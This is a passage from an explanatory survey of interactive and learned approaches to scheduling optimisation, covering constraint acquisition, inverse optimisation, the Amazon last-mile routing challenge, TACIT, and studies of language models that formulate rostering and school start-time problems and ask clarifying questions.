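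The study involved 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian firm that makes software for utilities. They had to repair schedules that were inefficient or broke a rule, answering half of the questions by hand and half with the tool. Across all questions, 54% of the answers reached by hand were correct, compared with 74% of those reached with the tool. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds by hand to 71 with the tool.

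These large gains cannot be credited to the explanations alone, because the tool also suggested changes and drew diagrams of travel and working time. The researchers also counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks. The tool did not help with every question. In one, a job needed two instruments that different operators held, so moving the job between them achieved nothing. Only 29% of respondents correctly answered that an instrument had to be moved instead.

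Checking only single moves and swaps can also miss improvements. Suppose operator 1 has two seven-hour jobs and operator 2 has four three-hour jobs, for totals of 14 and 12 hours. No single move or one-for-one swap reduces the larger total, but exchanging one seven-hour job for two three-hour jobs gives each operator 13 hours. A planner who asks only about moves and swaps may wrongly conclude that the schedule can't be improved.

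### When people steer the search

People can help a solver even when the formulation is complete, by pointing it towards promising solutions. Klau, Lesh and colleagues developed *human-guided search* for this purpose. In their routing application, users could change the priority of each customer before the program optimised again, and could return to earlier solutions. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers reported that the system could find better solutions to a vehicle routing problem.

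In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri E., Miloradović and colleagues tested a simpler division of labour, in which people make plans and the solver improves them. Sixteen volunteers planned missions for underwater vehicles with different sensors. Each task needed a particular sensor, and the aim was to finish the mission as early as possible. Participants planned three missions from scratch and tried to improve an existing plan for the other three, with between four and ten minutes for each.

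The solver was an evolutionary algorithm, and it ran either alone or from the participants' plans:

| Mission | Tasks | Vehicles | Did human starting plans improve the solver's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, new plan | 10 | 2 | No |
| Medium, new plan | 23 | 3 | Not significantly (p = 0.18) |
| Large, new plan | 32 | 4 | Yes |
| Small, existing plan | 10 | 2 | No |
| Medium, existing plan | 21 | 3 | Yes |
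| Large, existing plan | 32 | 4 | Yes |

In the medium mission with an existing plan, the median cost fell from about 54,000 to 49,000. People rarely beat the solver on their own, but their plans gave it better starting points. Some of the best results came when the solver repaired plans that broke the rules, for instance by leaving out a task.

Ameri E. and colleagues believe that people noticed geometric patterns on the map that the solver could not use. Part of the gain may also have come from more varied starting plans. In the missions with an existing plan, the solver working alone started from the same plan every time and kept reaching nearly the same result, whereas sixteen people gave it many different starts. The experiment did not compare their plans with equally varied plans from a computer. The researchers also think that a solver with more computing time would probably catch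 up. People's help with the search may therefore become less valuable as solvers improve, but people would still have to supply information missing from the model, such as the facts about Cara's Thursdays.

### Crews for energy sites

*CrewAId* (Klapperstueck, de Nijs and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these tools for everyday rostering. The team worked for several years with a company in the energy industry whose shift workers have multiple skills and stay on site for long periods. The company's planners put crews together, replace absent workers, and form temporary crews for maintenance. Doing this by hand took a lot of work and required detailed knowledge of personnel files and skills. The system lets planners explore and check rosters, and recover from conflicts, without being experts in optimisation.

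Monash University's *Crew Allocation and Repair*, the page for a project funded by the energy company Woodside's research initiative, appears to describe the same work. When someone is absent, the display shows who would replace whom and when, since one absence can set off a chain of replacements. The objective includes fairness, rest and expertise. Users can also tell the system not to use a particular person, or to keep a group in one crew. The second kind of request could cover the porters who share a car, if one of them told the planner about it.

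Klapperstueck and colleagues report that the company is deploying the system, and the project page describes it as in active use. This indicates that the company finds it useful, which small laboratory studies can't show, but we can't tell from use alone whether the rosters became fairer or how much time the planners saved.

### Trust in poor schedules and faults outside the display

All of this assumes that people can recognise a bad schedule. But someone who has watched the solver work or taken part in the process might become too willing to accept the result. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested this on the electrician problem.

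In the first, 28 people rated a good solver and a poor one whose routes were 30% longer. One version of each solver showed only the final schedule, and the other also showed the intermediate schedules and a line that fell as the distance decreased. Seeing this progress significantly raised trust in the poor solver but not in the good one. When both solvers showed their progress, 13 of the 28 people trusted the poor one more, compared with five when neither did. People with experience of optimisation or routing were misled too. A falling line shows that a solver is improving on its own earlier attempts, which a poor solver can also do.

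The second experiment had 30 participants and added a medium solver with routes 15% longer than the good one's. Ten people could only look at the schedules, ten could also change them by hand, and ten could change them by hand and press a button to find the best order of visits for one electrician. Half of those who could only look trusted the medium solver more than the good one, but nobody with the button did. Several participants said they trusted a schedule more after trying and failing to improve it. Those with the button improved the poor solver's schedules in five cases out of six on average, compared with 3.6 for those working only by hand.

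So the objection applies to people watching a solver, but mostly not to people testing its schedules. The groups were small, though, and mistakes had no consequences for the participants. They also had a single clear goal, total distance, and could see it change after every edit. Liu and colleagues expect the method to work less well when several goals conflict. The Terranova study shows a risk of relying on the tool. In one question, the tool recommended a schedule that was not optimal, and every respondent gave a finishing time that was optimal by the tool's standards.

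The worry that people fix only what the display shows is harder to dismiss. In the electrician, mission-planning and Terranova studies, the researchers told participants what a good schedule required, so these studies didn't test whether seeing a schedule reminds people of a forgotten requirement. A display also makes some faults much easier to see than others. On a grid of names and nights, the manager can easily see that Cara works Thursday. She won't see that the porters have different shifts if they appear on different pages, and she may not notice that Ana has worked six Saturdays in a row if the screen shows only one week.

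Showing the same roster in several ways would probably help, for instance as one person's last three months as well as the ward's next seven nights. Showing it to the staff who will work it before it becomes final would probably help too. The manager has no reason to check whether two porters share a car, but either porter would notice within seconds that he had no way home on Tuesday.

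## Learning missing rules from past schedules and corrections

A porter can object to a draft roster only if somebody shows it to him. Most organisations keep old schedules, and some keep records of the changes planners made before a schedule went out. If the two porters have swapped shifts for years and the hospital logged the swaps, the final rosters show them on duty together night after night, even though nobody wrote down why. Researchers have developed several ways to recover missing rules from such records or from a person's judgements of examples.

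### Yes-or-no questions about example rosters

In *constraint acquisition*, a program starts with a list of candidate rules and asks a person about examples to find out which rules are real. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (2020) describes QuAcq2, a version of the QuAcq algorithm.

Suppose the program treats each night as a variable whose value is a nurse's name. Its list has 28 candidates such as "Cara never works Thursday", one for each nurse and night, and six such as "Monday and Tuesday have different nurses". The manager's real rules, which she hasn't stated, are the ban on consecutive nights and Cara's free Thursdays. The program repeats these steps:

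1. It constructs an example that obeys every rule learned so far but breaks at least one remaining candidate, and asks whether the example is acceptable.
2. If the answer is yes, it deletes every candidate that the example breaks.
3. If the answer is no, it asks about smaller and smaller parts of the example until it has isolated a real rule, which it adds to the formulation.
4. It stops when it can't construct another such example.

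The manager might first accept the week Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, Ana, Ben, Cara. Her answer eliminates seven candidate rules, including "Ben never works Tuesday". The program then proposes Ben for both Monday and Tuesday, and she says no. Either Ben can't work Mondays or the two nights need different nurses. The program proposes Ben for Monday alone and she says yes, so the first rule it learns is that Monday and Tuesday need different nurses.

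The last two questions cover only part of a week. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) argues that people find such questions easier, because they only have to decide whether the fragment breaks a requirement, not whether it could be part of a complete schedule. Many of the fragments also come from an example that the person has just rejected. The paper's algorithm looks for every rule that a rejected example breaks, but this can produce many small questions that the person answers with yes.

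The program outputs a set of hard constraints equivalent to the manager's rules, provided that all her answers are correct and her rules are among the candidates. According to *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), some methods that learn from a fixed set of examples can cope with wrong answers, but methods that choose their own questions cannot. If the manager forgets Cara's teaching and accepts a roster with Cara on Thursday, the program deletes the rule against scheduling her then. The program also cannot find a rule that is missing from its list of candidates, such as one about the porters' shared car. And it has to learn "nobody works two nights running" as six separate rules, although the manager could have simply stated it.

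### Working backwards from past decisions

*Inverse optimisation* doesn't need anyone to answer questions. As Chan, Mahmood and Zhu define it in *Inverse Optimization* (2021), it starts with decisions and looks for an objective, constraints or both that would make them optimal or nearly so. When only the costs are unknown, the basic program is:

```
minimise     Σᵢ εᵢ
subject to   c·xⁱ − c·x ≤ εᵢ     for each past week i and every roster x feasible that week
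             c ∈ Θ
```

Here xⁱ is the roster that the planner chose in week i, and c·xⁱ is its cost under the unknown costs c. The first constraint allows the chosen roster to cost at most εᵢ more than any other feasible roster, so an εᵢ of zero means that the choice was optimal. The program finds the costs under which the planner's choices are as close to optimal as possible. Θ is the set of costs that the modeller allows. It must exclude zero, because if everything cost nothing, every roster would be optimal.

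An earlier paper with the same main title, *Inverse Optimization* (2015), shows why the error terms are useful. The classical method for linear problems has no εᵢ and requires the past decision to be exactly optimal. If that decision lies even slightly inside the feasible region, no permitted costs can explain it, because the planner could always have done better by moving towards the boundary.

There are usually too many feasible rosters to list, so the program begins with a few, calculates costs, and has a solver find the best roster under those costs. If that roster beats the planner's choice by more than the error allows, the program adds it to the list and recalculates the costs.

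Suppose the wages are known and only the manager's penalty for each night beyond a nurse's second is unknown. If last week's roster gave Ana five nights and Ben two, the penalty must be between 10 and 15, since only those values lead to that roster. If nobody worked more than two nights, the program can infer only that the penalty is at least 20, and another fifty ordinary weeks wouldn't narrow the range. A week when the manager paid agency nurses 300 a night to spare Ana extra nights would raise that minimum to 200.

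*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of linear problems, an objective almost always leads to a single best decision, but a range of different objectives leads to that same decision. The planner's choice therefore doesn't identify her objective.

A missing rule makes the problem worse, because the program then tries to account for the rule's effects through costs. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* with a simulated factory planner who divides 15 products among three plants. The planner maximises total return but never makes more than five products at any plant. When the program could adjust only the weights of three possible goals, all three came out at 1.00, which gave no indication of the planner's actual goal. The researchers then added a candidate rule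 for every possible limit on the number of products, each with its own weight. The weight on total return rose to about 49, the other two stayed at 1, and the five-product rule received a large weight at every plant.

They also simulated a planner who assigned five workers to ten time periods and respected one worker's wish to avoid late shifts only when demand was low. They did not tell the program which worker this was or at what level of demand the planner stopped respecting the wish. The program recovered the general pattern, though not the exact weights. But it had a candidate rule about late shifts because the imagined analyst already knew that some workers disliked them. Like constraint acquisition, the method selects from rules that somebody has thought of.

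### Copying an expert's choices

The charge nurse who avoids rostering certain colleagues together may be looking for a workable schedule rather than the best one. In his thesis proposal, Gombolay notes that experts typically settle for a schedule that meets the relevant requirements. His method, *apprenticeship scheduling*, therefore learns to predict the expert's next choice without modelling an objective.

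The input is a series of past decisions, each recorded with the options available at the time. Suppose a charge nurse assigns a new patient to Ben when Ana and Cara are also free. The program records two comparisons, Ben over Ana and Ben over Cara, and describes each by measurable features such as how many patients each nurse already has. After many decisions, it trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict which of two options the expert would prefer. To make a schedule, it uses these predictions to rank the available options, takes the top one, and repeats.

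Gombolay and his colleagues tested this on three kinds of task. On artificial scheduling and routing problems, the program picked the same action as a simulated expert up to 95% of the time after seeing 15 schedules, and it still learned the expert's approach well when up to 20% of the expert's decisions were wrong. In a game about defending a ship against missiles, it learned from 15 perfect schedules by human experts and outperformed the average expert in a statistically significant share of scenarios. On a labour ward in Boston, nurses and doctors accepted 90% of the recommendations the program generated as good ones.

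The output is a procedure for making choices, so the manager has no list of rules to check. The procedure also has no guarantee of quality, so the researchers used the schedule it produced as the starting point for branch and bound. A good first solution lets the solver discard more branches early. On the missile problem, the combination found optimal solutions up to 9.5 times faster than optimisation alone and could solve problems twice as complex as those the experts had demonstrated.

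### What Amazon's drivers did with their routes

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a public contest in learning from past decisions. Amazon gives its delivery drivers a computed route, but they often depart from it. In its announcement, Amazon attributed this to drivers' knowledge that routing models leave out, such as which roads are hard to navigate, where to park, and which stops go well together. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021), which presents a method for the same data, also treats the departures as a sign of tacit knowledge and preference.

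*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) describes the data and the entry that won the $100,000 first prize. Amazon released 6,112 routes from 17 American depots, with an average of 148 stops each. For every route, teams could see the travel times between stops, each stop's delivery zone, and the order in which the driver had visited the stops. Amazon also rated each route High, Medium or Low without saying why. The teams had to predict the drivers' order on 3,072 hidden routes.

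The score measured how far a predicted order was from the driver's, partly by position in the sequence and partly by travel time. A perfect match scored 0, and random orders averaged about 0.92. The shortest possible routes scored 0.070, so they resembled the drivers' routes fairly closely. Yet on the 1,107 High routes without failed deliveries, the drivers' orders took 12.9% longer than the shortest ones, about 204 minutes compared with 181.

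Cook and colleagues looked for patterns in these routes and turned them into rules, with a penalty for breaking each one:

| Rules in force (each row keeps those above it) | Score |
|---|---|
| None: the shortest route | 0.070 |
| Finish one zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Finish a group of zones with similar codes before leaving it | 0.038 |
| Visit the zones in each group in the order of their codes | 0.028 |
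| Follow the zone order of the most similar past route | 0.020 |

One driver visited zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, working up one column and down the next. The solver could follow the rules in about a second per route. An earlier version of the program scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, and the runner-up scored 0.0353.

The order of the zones affected the score far more than the order of stops inside them. When Cook and colleagues gave their program the driver's actual zone order, the score fell to 0.005. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), the second-placed team's report, found that shuffling the stops within each zone still gave a score of only about 0.02 if the zone order was right. In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), Wu,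 Song and colleagues at Amazon Web Services learned the probability of each sequence of zones instead of writing rules, and scored 0.0374.

Holani and colleagues later applied inverse optimisation to the same data. Learning a separate cost for travel between each pair of zones lowered the score from 0.063 to 0.057, and two rules about grouping zones achieved almost the same score without learned travel costs. Using both gave 0.053, still more than twice the winning score, probably because the winners also had rules about the order of zones.

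It is much less clear that these rules are the drivers' tacit knowledge. A driver who sorts out parking in his head is unlikely to think in codes like A-2.3C, whereas planning software might well use them. Cook and colleagues suspect that Amazon's algorithms produced the large-scale patterns and that drivers made only local adjustments. They couldn't check, because Amazon didn't release the routes it had proposed to the drivers. The winning rules may therefore describe how an older program planned routes more than what the drivers knew. A program needs both the original proposal and the person's corrections to learn what the person contributed.

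### One correction, three explanations

Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, study records that contain both. They illustrate the difficulty with a manufacturer that makes x motors and assembles y machines:

```
maximise     2x + 5y
subject to   2x + 3y ≤ 10
             x + y ≤ 4
             x and y are whole numbers, 0 or more
```

The solver returns (0, 3), meaning no motors and three machines, for a value of 15. The user changes this to (2, 2), which is worth only 14, because each machine needs a motor. That rule, x ≥ y, was missing from the formulation, and under it (2, 2) is the best plan.

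Bouscary and colleagues point out that many other constraints, or a different objective, would explain the same correction. Perhaps the factory can never assemble more than two machines. Or perhaps motors are worth more and machines less than the formulation assumes, so the true objective is 3x + 4y. Under that objective, (2, 2) scores 14 and (0, 3) scores 12.

More corrections can help. Suppose that the limits rise the next week from 10 and 4 to 15 and 6. The original formulation now gives (0, 5), and the user corrects it to (3, 3). This rules out the cap, because three machines exceed it, but the changed objective still fits:

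| Formulation | Best plan, limits 10 and 4 | Best plan, limits 15 and 6 | Best plan, limits 12 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 3) | (0, 5) | (0, 4) |
| With x ≥ y | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| With y ≤ 2 | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| With objective 3x + 4y | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |

The last column shows a case that would distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The program could wait until a week has limits of 12 and 4, or ask the user now whether she would accept four machines and no motors. If she says no, the program can rule out the changed objective.

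The user's reason for rejecting a plan helps the modeller more than the rejection alone. If x is the number of motors and y the number of machines, the rules x ≥ y and x = y both fit every correction so far, including her rejection of four machines without motors. But x = y would also stop the factory from making spare motors. Once the user explains that each machine needs a motor, the modeller knows to write x ≥ y.

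### Adding a language model's general knowledge

Anyone who reads the words "motors" and "machines" would probably guess the right rule at once, but couldn't infer it from the inequalities alone. TACIT, a system by Bouscary and colleagues, therefore combines a language model, which can use the names and descriptions in a formulation, with optimisation, which can check a guess against the record. It works from pairs of proposed and corrected solutions and searches for repairs in two directions.

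In one direction, optimisation comes first. It looks for a *cut*, an inequality that every corrected solution satisfies and at least some of the rejected ones break, with a preference for cuts that have few terms. The language model then tidies the cut and generalises it. In one test, the hidden rule was that employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day. Optimisation found a cut that applied only to day 7:

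```
0.5·x₃,₇ + 0.5·x₅,₇ ≤ 0.5
```

The language model extended it to every day:

```
x₃,d + x₅,d ≤ 1     for each day d
```

In the other direction, the language model proposes the form of a repair and leaves the numbers blank. For a transport problem, it suggested that goods might travel in batches of a fixed size, and optimisation using the corrections gave a size of two. Repairs of this type can add new variables to a formulation, which cuts cannot do.

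The system also tries adjusting the objective. It scores each candidate formulation by the share of cases it explains. A formulation explains a case if, under it, the corrected solution is optimal or close to it and the rejected one is worse. The best candidate becomes the starting point for the next round.

The researchers tested TACIT on 38 faulty formulations from nine classes of problem, including workforce assignment and vehicle routing. An attempt succeeded if the new formulation gave a feasible solution within 1% of the best on all 256 test cases, and a formulation counted as repaired if at least one of five attempts succeeded. With the strongest language model, TACIT repaired 30 of the 38 formulations (78.9%). The best alternative, in which the same language model rewrote the whole formulation by itself, repaired 23 (60.5%). A single attempt succeeded 64.2% of the time on average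 with TACIT, compared with 46.8% for the language model alone.

With a weaker language model, proposals succeeded in 21.1% of attempts when the model also guessed the numbers, 41.1% when optimisation filled them in, and 45.3% when the cuts were added as well.

All of the corrections were simulated. For each case, the researchers solved the faulty formulation to get the proposal and the true formulation to get the "correction", so the simulated planner was consistent and made no mistakes. When they instead used corrections up to 5% worse than the best solution, the weaker model's success rate fell modestly, from 45.3% to 40.5%, but even these corrections always obeyed the hidden rules. The standard test used 128 cases for each formulation, which a ward that makes one roster a month would need more than ten years to collect. With only 32 cases, the success rate was still 36.3%.

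TACIT never has to question its users, which Bouscary and colleagues count as an advantage. This saves users time, but in the motor example, asking one question achieves more than a second correction.

### Habit, favouritism and error

Past schedules also contain many patterns that nobody would defend as knowledge. Suppose Ana has had every Saturday off for two years. She might care for her father on Saturdays, she might have asked for one Saturday off and the manager then kept copying the old roster, or the manager might simply like her. In each case, a program would learn the same constraint, x = 0 for Ana on night 6. Once the constraint is in the formulation, the solver will give Ana every Saturday off until someone removes it, and the other nurses will find it harder to object to a rule than to a favour.

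Researchers in this field sometimes try to learn planners' habits as well as their constraints. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026), which deals with transporting logs, lists "temporal habits" among planners' unwritten rules, alongside tacit restrictions on what is feasible. It leaves disruptions during the work to other methods. This keeps the effects of a lorry's breakdown from being learned as a rule, but it does not distinguish a practice that has a good reason from an old custom if planners follow both every week.

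The Amazon data contain a more concrete example. Some customers had delivery windows, and the drivers missed 647 of them on the 1,107 High routes. Routes that completely ignored the windows missed about as many, at most 695. When Cook and colleagues added the windows to their best set of rules, the score got worse, so they left them out. That was sensible in a contest to match drivers' routes, and the misses amounted to only about one stop in 250. But a company that adopted the winning rules unchanged would give up on its delivery windows because its drivers sometimes missed them. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the contest for a related omission, since it did not consider the total cost of a route, which is one of the industry's main goals.

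Gombolay's program tolerated an expert who was wrong in up to a fifth of decisions. Occasional mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but favouritism pushes every decision the same way, so more data only reinforce it. If 412 Food Rescue had trained a program on its dispatchers' past choices, the program would probably have learned to send most donations to the same few organisations. Gombolay also warns that experts may reasonably disagree. If one charge nurse gives the hardest patients to her most experienced colleague and another shares them out, a program trained on both nurses' decisions may learn a compromise that neither would choose.

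Somebody therefore has to approve a learned rule before the solver enforces it, and some methods make this easier than others. In constraint acquisition, a person has at least judged the examples behind each rule, though she may have answered from habit. TACIT produces explicit constraints, so a modeller can show the manager "employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day" and ask why. The two employees may have quarrelled, or may take turns looking after a child. Apprenticeship scheduling produces no explicit rules to accept or reject, so the manager can only look at the schedules it makes.

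A solver can help by calculating how much the ward would save without a rule, but dropping the rule about Ana's Saturdays would save nothing, so this check would not reveal a problem with it. The manager is also a poor choice as the only judge of the rule, because she may have granted it as a favour. Ben, who has worked most of those Saturdays, should be asked too.

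## Language models that write the optimisation model

Somebody has to ask Ben that question and turn his answer into mathematics. Language models can now write the mathematical formulation, a technique called *autoformulation*. In 2026, several research groups tested whether the models can also ask the right questions.

### From a paragraph to a roster

Suppose the ward manager types that she needs one nurse a night for a week, that nobody should work more than two nights, and that she wants the cheapest roster. She adds the four nurses' rates. A typical system then goes through these steps:

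1. The language model picks out the decisions, the objective and the constraints from her description.
2. It writes them as a formulation, with a variable for each nurse and night.
3. It translates the formulation into code that a solver can run.
4. The solver searches for the cheapest roster and returns the value of each variable.
5. The language model reports the result in ordinary language.

Simplified, the main part of the code might look like this:

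```
minimise  sum(cost[n] * x[n,t]  for n in nurses, t in nights)
for t in nights:   sum(x[n,t] for n in nurses) == 1
for n in nurses:   sum(x[n,t] for t in nights) <= 2
```

The solver returns 28 zeros and ones. If x[1,1] is 1, the language model reports that Ana works Monday.

A language model could also write the roster itself, but it would often break a rule. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading language models on 200 fully specified problems without a solver. The best of them, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every constraint in 65.0% of the problems, but it also came within 0.1% of the best objective value in only 30.5%. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same problems. On the hardest examples of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 2% of the time when it reasoned in words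 and 80% of the time when it wrote code for a solver.

The solver can't correct mistakes in the other steps. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested language models on scheduling school start times and found errors in the code and the reports. One program correctly counted from 1 when numbering one school but counted from 0 when numbering another. On the ward, that mistake would give Cara's free Thursdays to Ben. Sometimes the solver found a good schedule, but the language model misread the list of values and presented a schedule the solver had never produced.

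### Stated rules that go missing

Comparing the formulation with the manager's description can reveal a rule that was translated wrongly, but not a rule she never mentioned. If she says that nobody should work more than two nights, anyone making the comparison can see that the formulation lacks this limit. But if she doesn't mention that Cara teaches on Friday mornings, the formulation can match her description exactly and still allow a schedule that puts Cara on Thursday night.

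OPT-Engine tests how well language models translate stated rules into an optimisation model. It generates examples of ten standard problems at any size, and a solver computes the correct answer to each. Chen and colleagues changed some of the examples by describing the same problem in more complicated language, adding a constant to the objective, or adding one or two simple constraints. The complicated language and the constant made little difference to accuracy, but the extra constraints consistently lowered it.

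One of the problems was to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a backpack. The added rules were that exactly one of items 1 and 2 must go in, and that taking item 3 reduces the backpack's capacity by 2 kg:

```
x₁ + x₂ = 1
Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ ≤ C − 2x₃
```

Here xᵢ is 1 if item i is included, wᵢ is its weight and C is the capacity. The rules add little difficulty for a solver. Chen and colleagues traced failures to errors such as the language model leaving out constraints. They suspect that language models rely on the textbook versions of these problems, which are probably common in the training data.

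This matters for rostering because every ward adds its own details to the textbook problem. The result for objectives is less reassuring than it looks, because adding a constant to an objective doesn't change which solution is best. A language model that handles that change well might still struggle with a manager's unusual goal.

### The courier who may not return

Suppose a delivery manager asks for a courier's shortest route without saying whether the courier must return to the depot. One customer lives 2 km west of the depot and another 5 km east, on the same straight road. If the courier must return, the route is 14 km in either order, so the solver may choose either. If she can go home from her last stop, the route is 9 km if she visits the western customer first and 12 km if she visits the eastern one first.

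A language model makes a *silent assumption* when it fills in a missing requirement without asking, for example by adding the rule "every route returns to the depot". If routes could have ended elsewhere, the solver may return one that is 3 km too long and still prove it the shortest, because the proof covers only routes that follow the added rule.

The courier example comes from Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, who define when a description is complete enough to formulate:

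```
complete      if  |{ φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P) }| = 1
incomplete    if  |{ φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P) }| > 1
```

P is the description so far, and B(P) is the set of plausible ways to fill in what it leaves open. For each c in B(P), φ(P, c) is the structure of the resulting formulation, and the vertical bars denote the number of different structures. The manager's request allows two, so it is incomplete.

Nobody can list every plausible way to fill the gaps in a real request, so Ge and colleagues built their test, OR-Clarify, by hiding facts from complete descriptions. They split each description into single facts and left the business setting and the numbers visible. Facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions could be hidden unless the visible text already implied them. For instance, a figure of 15,000 available production hours implies a limit on production, but a demand for 1,000 units doesn't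 show whether the factory may deliver some of them late. They then hid about half of the eligible facts at random.

This produced 100 cases, each with one to five hidden facts, for a total of 178. The researchers classed 158 of them as core. A core fact can change the problem itself, such as whether the courier returns, or make the formulation materially wrong, such as whether unmet demand carries a penalty. The other 20 were secondary, such as whether a vehicle's schedule may run past midnight.

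The language model under test reads the incomplete description and asks a simulated user questions until it declares itself ready to write the formulation. The simulated user knows the hidden facts but answers only what the language model asks. A judge then checks the transcript. The language model gets credit for a fact only if it asked about that particular requirement, or openly checked an assumption about it, before declaring itself ready. A catch-all question such as "Is there anything else?" gets no credit. A run succeeds only if the language model recovers every core fact in the case.

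Ge and colleagues tested four language models, with five runs per case. The best, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 58.3% of runs, whether it asked open questions or offered multiple-choice answers. The other three succeeded in 43% to 51% of runs. All four averaged fewer than four questions per run.

### Keeping a list of gaps

Ge and colleagues also propose InterOPT, a method that separates finding missing requirements from choosing questions. In each round, the language model looks for missing requirements in six categories, such as time limits and whether a rule is hard or soft, and adds up to three to a running list. It then drafts three questions about items still on the list and selects one. The language model decides when to stop, even if items remain on the list.

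They ran this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared it with the same language model asking questions in its own way. They also adapted the interview stage of ORPilot, an existing modelling system:

| Setting | Method | Runs that recovered every core fact | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Language model alone | 47.2% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Open questions | InterOPT | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.56 |
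| Open questions | ORPilot interview | 58.3% | 4.9 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice | Language model alone | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 10.0 | 0.37 |

InterOPT had the highest score in the multiple-choice setting, but it asked about ten questions, roughly four times as many as the language model alone. That is a lot when the average case has fewer than two hidden facts, and a ward manager might give up before the end. With open questions, InterOPT did worse than the ORPilot interview. Its main fault there was stopping too early, in 40.6% of its runs.

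Asking more questions did not always recover more facts. When Ge and colleagues removed the part of InterOPT that selects among drafted questions, the open version asked 9.5 questions a run and succeeded less often, in 50.6% of runs, but it made fewer than half as many silent assumptions.

The scoring counts only questions about the hidden facts. A language model that asks whether the courier can carry frozen food gets no credit if the original description never mentioned frozen food, even though a real delivery manager might very much welcome the question.

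### Principals and parents played by a language model

In OR-Clarify, the conversation ends before anyone sees a solution. Drossman and colleagues studied conversations in which people react to proposed schedules. They simplified a problem that San Francisco's school district faced to ten schools and three possible start times, which gives 59,049 (3¹⁰) schedules. The district wants to change existing start times as little as possible. It also wants to spread pupils across the three times, because it needs more buses if many start at once.

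A language model played the stakeholders: principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators. Each stakeholder had a hidden utility function that scored any schedule s:

```
U(s) = w₁ f₁(s) + w₂ f₂(s) + w₃ f₃(s)
```

The weights add up to 1. The first term, f₁, is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on when the stakeholder's own school starts. The second is 1 if the largest number of pupils starting at once stays below the stakeholder's limit, and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 if the average change in start times stays below another limit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a principal has weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A schedule gives her school the middle start time and keeps the number of pupils below her limit, but changes start times too much on average. Its utility is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0, or 0.45. If the best possible schedule for her has a utility of 0.75, this one scores 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6.

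The simulated principal is not supposed to state these numbers. She might say that mornings are hard for families or, if her instructions tell her to be precise, that the load should stay below 2,100 pupils. Combining 109 utility functions with two styles of speech and two kinds of feedback gave 436 stakeholders. Each talked to eight versions of the scheduling system, giving 3,488 conversations.

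The most structured system, running on GPT-4.1, found a best possible schedule for the stakeholder in 65.1% of conversations. When the stakeholder could send only one message and get one schedule back, the system did so in 16.7% of cases. Telling stakeholders to share everything in that message raised the figure only to 26.3%. Drossman and colleagues conclude that people discover preferences through conversation. For example, their simulated stakeholders often asked for a later start and objected to crowding only after seeing a crowded schedule.

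Part of the gap must arise simply because a conversation allows more attempts than a single exchange. The conversations averaged about six and a half turns, and the researchers counted the best schedule found in any turn. Each stakeholder could also use a tool that reported when a schedule had reached the highest possible utility, at which point the conversation ended. A real principal has no such tool, and she may accept the third schedule without knowing that a fourth would have suited her better. The system succeeded in 76.1% of conversations when stakeholders were precise and their tool also identified what was wrong with a schedule, compared with 44.0% when they were vague and the tool reported only whether the schedule was the best possible.

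### How much freedom to give the language model

Drossman and colleagues compared four designs, each on all 436 stakeholders:

| Design | Best schedule found | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| The same, with a description of the problem and a basic formulation | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| The same, with the solver's output converted into a readable schedule | 54.8% | 6.1 |
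| Fixed tools in place of free code | 65.1% | 6.5 |

The general chatbot often skipped optimisation and tried schedules one at a time, which would not work with hundreds of schools. The second design also received a ready-made program for running the solver, so the description may not account for all of the improvement.

The final design allowed the language model to make only four kinds of change. It could fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight of a goal, set a limit on a goal, or remove a constraint. In one conversation with a system that wrote its own code instead, a simulated principal wanted her school to start at 9:30 and asked for pupils to be spread more evenly over the day. The system offered to test what would happen if some schools had no start time. She agreed, and it rewrote the rule so that one school, McCoppin, didn't need one. She had no way of seeing that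 the code now allowed a schedule that no district could use. None of the four changes in the final design could remove the rule that every school must have a start time, so that design couldn't make this mistake.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to foresee what people will ask for. A parent with a child at each of two schools might want both to start at the same time, but none of the four tools can express that directly. The system could fix a start time for both, which is stricter than her request. Similarly, users of the electrician tool couldn't exclude one electrician.

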